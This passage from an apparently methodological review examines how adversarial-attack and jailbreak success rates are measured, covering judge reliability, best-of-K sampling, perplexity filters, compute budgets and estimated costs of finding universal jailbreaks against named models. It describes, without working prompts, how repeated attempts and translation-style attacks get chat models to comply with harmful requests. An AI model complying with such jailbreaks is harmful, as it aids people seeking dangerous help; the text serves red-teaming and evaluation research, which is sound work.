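It can also be too lenient. In one rewrite that *AtomEval* counts as a valid success, GPT-4.1 described Danger UXB as a type of desk that "shares its name with a well-known British television series". This is arguably a claim about the desk and not the series, and evidence about the series doesn't refute it. The valid rewrite of the *Reign Over Me* claim has a similar weakness. It attributes the date to insider reports, and the film's real date doesn't refute that, because insiders could have reported a different one.

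Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, require entailment in both directions:

Eq(q, q′) = Entail(q ⇒ q′) and Entail(q′ ⇒ q)

Their attacks reword a question q about a given passage until the model's answer no longer fits the passage. The stricter rule makes sense here, because a question with an added condition may have a different answer. A language model judges the equivalence, and only equivalent rewrites count towards the success rate. On 150 examples, its verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 with one human annotator and 0.64 with another. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

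One of the attacks appends up to three tokens to the question. Sharma and colleagues treat the result as equivalent to the original because the tokens add no meaning. This attack had the highest success rate for most of the open models, but they acknowledge that it isn't strictly comparable with attacks that reword the question.

### Language models as judges of validity

Other researchers ask a language model to judge the whole text. In *SECA* (2025), GPT-4.1-Mini answers yes or no on whether a rewritten prompt is equivalent to the original. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, use a similarity score instead. They set the minimum at 6 for Llama-3-70B and 7 for GPT-4o because the two models used the scale differently. When they read the results of one attack on spam, they found that many rewrites kept only fragments of the message, even though Llama had scored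 them as highly similar.

Judges can instead check whether the correct answer has changed. In *S1-EC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add misleading text to the inputs of models that choose between fixed options. Three language models checked 400 successful attacks and, on average, judged the correct answer unchanged in 96.75% of them. The paper reports no human check of these verdicts. Up to 9.75% of the successes could have drawn an objection, if no two judges objected to the same text.

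A high approval rate doesn't show that a judge can find the bad cases. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested this on 348 pairs of English sentences, each labelled to show which sentence is acceptable. About 20 people had judged every pair, and for 19 pairs they didn't support the label. A judge that approved every label would therefore be right 94.5% of the time. When three language models chose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, compared with 47% for a single person.

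These rates come from a grammar task and may not carry over to attacks. But if the judges in *S1-EC* found only one in five of the changed answers, the average of 3.25% they reported would mean that about 16% of answers had changed.

Tang and Qu also found a bias in the other direction. Across English and Quebec French, other language models did 18.9 percentage points worse on the good pairs that one of the judges wrongly flagged than on the ones it accepted, so removing the flagged pairs hid real failures. The same could happen with attacks if a judge makes the same mistake as the victim model and therefore rejects a valid rewrite.

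*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies a stricter rule alongside human annotation and an entailment filter, keeping a paraphrase only if every judge considers it equivalent. Unanimity should let fewer bad paraphrases through, but only if the judges make different mistakes. In Tang and Qu's English data, a majority vote of the three models found 11% of the bad labels, which suggests that the models often missed the same ones.

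### How well do people agree?

Human judges also disagree about whether a rewrite preserves meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told language models to polish scientific claims or insert a single word without changing the facts. Four researchers then judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. They said it had in 81.8% of 391 judgments, but one reported a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%.

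For the 109 claims with two judgments, the researchers agreed 78.9% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.25. This is mostly because 83% of those judgments were "yes", so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on

0.83² + 0.17² = 71.8%

of claims. Gwet's AC1, a measure less affected by such imbalance, was 0.71. The experts who checked *AtomEval* had a kappa of 0.84, but their claims were shorter and their sample had nearly equal numbers of valid and invalid rewrites.

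For doubtful cases, Wu and colleagues told their annotators to ask whether any possible evidence could support one version and not the other. By this test, changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" alters the claim, while calling the method "fantastic" does not. The test also rules out factual additions, so it would reject many rewrites that *AtomEval* accepts.

### Texts that don't make a factual claim

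None of these tests for facts carries over easily to sentiment. Rewriting "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as "Don't bother with the film, but get the soundtrack" keeps the advice, but the rewrite would fail *AtomEval*'s check because it drops the composer's name. A rewrite could also keep every criticism in the original, add enough praise to make the review positive, and still pass. The correct label depends on the balance of the whole text, so asking several readers to relabel the rewrite is probably still the better test.

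Some texts have no correct label that readers could check. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) rewrites scientific abstracts to get higher scores from automated reviewers. Its human evaluation compared the attack with ordinary paraphrasing and found no significant difference in how well the two preserved meaning. Ordinary paraphrasing is a sensible baseline because even a harmless paraphrase loses some meaning. But the evaluation seems to have had only two raters, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

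Software that detects machine-written text labels a text by who wrote it, so a change of meaning doesn't affect the correct label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, had language models rewrite human texts in 36 ways to evade such detectors. In a sample of 300, annotators found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. That standard is much looser than keeping the facts, and a rewrite that changed the year of *Reign Over Me* from 2007 to 2010 would meet it. It may be enough for testing a detector, but a student who needs a correct essay would want the facts checked too. Some of the 36 methods also mix human and machine-written passages, and a single label of "human" or "machine" is doubtful for those texts.

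## What does success mean when the target is a chat model and there is no correct label?

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a chat model answer a request that it should refuse, such as one for help setting up a phishing website. The answer has no correct label to flip. The attacker can word the request in any way, so its distance from an original hardly matters. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded.

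The choice of judge can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and compared three automatic judges:

| Judge | What counts as a success | Translation attack | Average of all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 96.0% | 68.3% |
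| Trained classifier | The answer's risk score is above 0.5 | 62.7% | 20.0% |
| Language model with written criteria | The answer is specific, convincing and not a refusal | 2.7% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first under two of the judges and last under the third. On one victim model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

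Many of the victim models in this literature, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023, so results on them show how attack success is measured but not how safe current chat models are.

### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable if both estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial would lack conceptual coherence if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

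They find a similar mismatch in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. For each request, the new method drew 8 responses from Llama 2 under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. The rival method drew a single response.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each response to a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and all K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

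1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. A method that works once in a hundred tries would therefore score 0.98 by the first count and 0.01 by the second. The rival may still be the weaker method, but we can't conclude that by comparing 0.89 with 0.31.

The formula applies to one request at a time, so you can't apply it using only an average over requests. Suppose 20% of single responses succeed. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, almost all of them will succeed at least once in 49 tries. But if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the best-of-49 rate is still 20%.

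Chouldechova and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they repeated the Llama 2 experiment at higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random. The single-response rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

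An attack should therefore have to beat simply repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 published requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods reported a success rate of 31% for the unchanged requests with one response each, and 88% for its best method with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But most of the other methods scored below 60%, so they may well have been less effective than repeating the request.

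Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 with their 50 requests. With one response per unchanged request, the success rate was 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. One of the researchers read the answers and put the rate at about 42%, by an informal standard.

The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, one attack had a success rate of 64% and another 32% when the first was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both were allowed up to five, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. This change also reduced the first attack's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

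### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even a fair count can mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate with one response per request. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected success rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

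Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different kinds of error. Their figures imply these error rates:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge is quicker to call its answers harmful. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them, since the formula rearranges to

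α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This requires separate error rates for each victim model, and preferably for each attack, but papers rarely report them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack for which changing the judge reversed which of two Claude models appeared more vulnerable. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests against one model and 40% against the other. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

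Best-of-K counting makes false positives more likely, because each extra response is another chance for the judge to err. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the earlier formula again gives 0.98 for 392 responses per request, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 98% of requests.

The requests can also undermine the measurement. Some of the 160 requests in the comparison of 17 methods are harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The comparison reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven.

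### Are model judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges with human ratings. The experiment used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with four open models and five attack methods, one of which repeated the requests unchanged. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged responses as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful.

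The researchers tested four other judges on 2,746 of the rated responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On repeated, unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

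Moving the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem. For one judge, the probability that a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Agreement between judges didn't guarantee that they were right either, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

Most of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged seem not to have been harmful. The paper counts 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful, which is 22%, but it reports the share as 78%. The count is probably right, since the lowest rating was the most common.

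These results seem to contradict *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), in which Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses by hand and found that the same HarmBench judge classified 92% of them correctly. The judge wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless responses and missed 18% of the harmful ones.

Much of the difference probably comes from which responses people labelled. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise. The coin-flip experiment kept only flagged responses, which excluded nearly all of these refusals, so its accuracy figures don't describe how judges perform on all responses.

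They still matter for best-of-K counting, which depends entirely on flagged responses. The error rates that Boreiko and colleagues report imply that about 29% of their responses were harmful, in which case about 89% of the responses the judge flags are harmful. If only 1% of responses were harmful, the same error rates would mean that 17% of flagged responses were harmful. A judge can therefore be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the successes of an attack that makes thousands of attempts.

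*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, from first place to last. The correction may lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses. If each of ten flagged responses independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one is. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

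A newer judge did better on newer models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used a judge that flagged a response only if it complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained the expected harmful content. On 600 hand-labelled responses from four commercial models, the judge agreed with people 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. In a random sample of 100 GPT-5.5 responses, the judge flagged two but people found none harmful, so a measured rate of 2% can correspond to a true rate of zero.

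### What takes the place of distance

Attacks on classifiers must stay close to an original text so that the old label still applies. For jailbreaks, the equivalent check is whether the output serves the original request. Timm and colleagues told their labellers to reject a harmful answer if it answered a different question, or if the attack had distorted the request too much. Because checking the output leaves the input unrestricted, researchers have proposed limits on how unlikely the input text may be and how much compute the attacker may use.

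Boreiko and colleagues limit the perplexity of the input. Their language model only counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of ordinary text:

P(w₂ | w₁) = (times w₂ follows w₁) / (times w₁ occurs)

Adding one to each token pair's count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The perplexity of an eight-token stretch is the geometric mean of 1/P over its seven pairs, and it must stay below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. Perplexity can't measure distance from an original, but it doesn't need to here. Since the counts don't depend on the victim model, the same limit applies to every model in a comparison.

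The filter blocked nearly all attempts by the strongest attack in its original form. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attack to pass the filter, it succeeded on 82% of requests on average across ten models, compared with 89% without a filter. A success rate measured against a filter is therefore of little use unless the attacker has tried to pass it. A stricter filter, which 95% of ordinary text passes, held the attack's success rate to about 25% on Llama 2 7B. But such filters also reject legitimate text. Even the looser one rejected 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

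Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead measure how much computation the attacker uses. They borrow the idea from computer security, where the effort needed to break a system is called its "work factor". They plot the success rate against the average number of arithmetic operations per request, and report the number at which the rate reaches 50%. Against the base version of Tulu 3, an open model, three attacks all reached 100% within ten steps, but they passed 50% after 9.2, 11.2 and 59.3 trillion operations.

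These totals include the judge's computation. If the victim model is the same size as the judge, the paper's average text lengths imply that judging accounts for roughly 85% to 92% of the computation in the least demanding attack. An attacker who reads the answers instead of running a judge would avoid that computation. Even the most demanding attack took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each.

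A third proposal counts calls to the victim model, as query budgets do for classifiers. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reason that each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A failure scores 0 and a success scores

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum. A success therefore never loses more than a fifth of its value. One attack with a budget of 20 rounds fell from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8% and from 60% to 48% on three models. Each new figure is exactly 80% of the old one, so every success paid the full penalty, and the score adds nothing to the ordinary rate. N is also each attack's own budget, so using all of 20 rounds costs as much as using all of 250. The same N for every attack would make the scores easier to compare. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number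 of attempts, which avoids choosing a penalty.

Timm and colleagues estimated how much an attacker with their software would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the test requests in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could only estimate a minimum cost for those models. They consider the estimates more useful for comparing models than as real prices.

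### Success rates as proof that a failure exists

Several researchers defend counting an attack on a request as successful if any attempt succeeds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call the usual single rate "not wrong, but incomplete". They ran one attack on Mistral 7B under nine settings. The success rate averaged 39.7% across the settings and was 69% under the best one, but the attack succeeded on 88% of the requests under at least one setting. They argue that developers should use the 88% figure to decide what to fix, because an attacker can try every setting.

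This is a good reason to report the 88%, but not to compare it with another attack's single-setting rate. The 88% also doesn't show that the settings exploit different weaknesses. The three best settings had success rates of 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes were independent, at least one of the three would succeed on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%, of the requests. The actual 88% could therefore come from extra attempts alone.

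Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of attacks from their criticism, calling it an "existence proof" because it aims to find examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. Nguyen and colleagues accept that one success shows a vulnerability, but add that a single refusal doesn't rule out a vulnerability. Timm and colleagues argue that any universal jailbreak in a field this dangerous is reason enough to improve a model's safeguards.

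The defence is convincing if someone has checked the successful answer. One confirmed harmful answer proves that the failure exists, whatever the judge's error rates, but a hundred answers that the judge flagged and nobody checked may not. The success rate adds little to the proof because it depends on who chose the attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the 1,000 attacks that Timm and colleagues assembled at random were universal, compared with 77% of the 500 that an expert assembled.

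A result of zero is weaker evidence. If a share p of all possible attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is 0.3%. So even with a perfect judge, finding none in 1,000 can't rule out a share of up to about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues drew their random attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of those would be more than 300,000.
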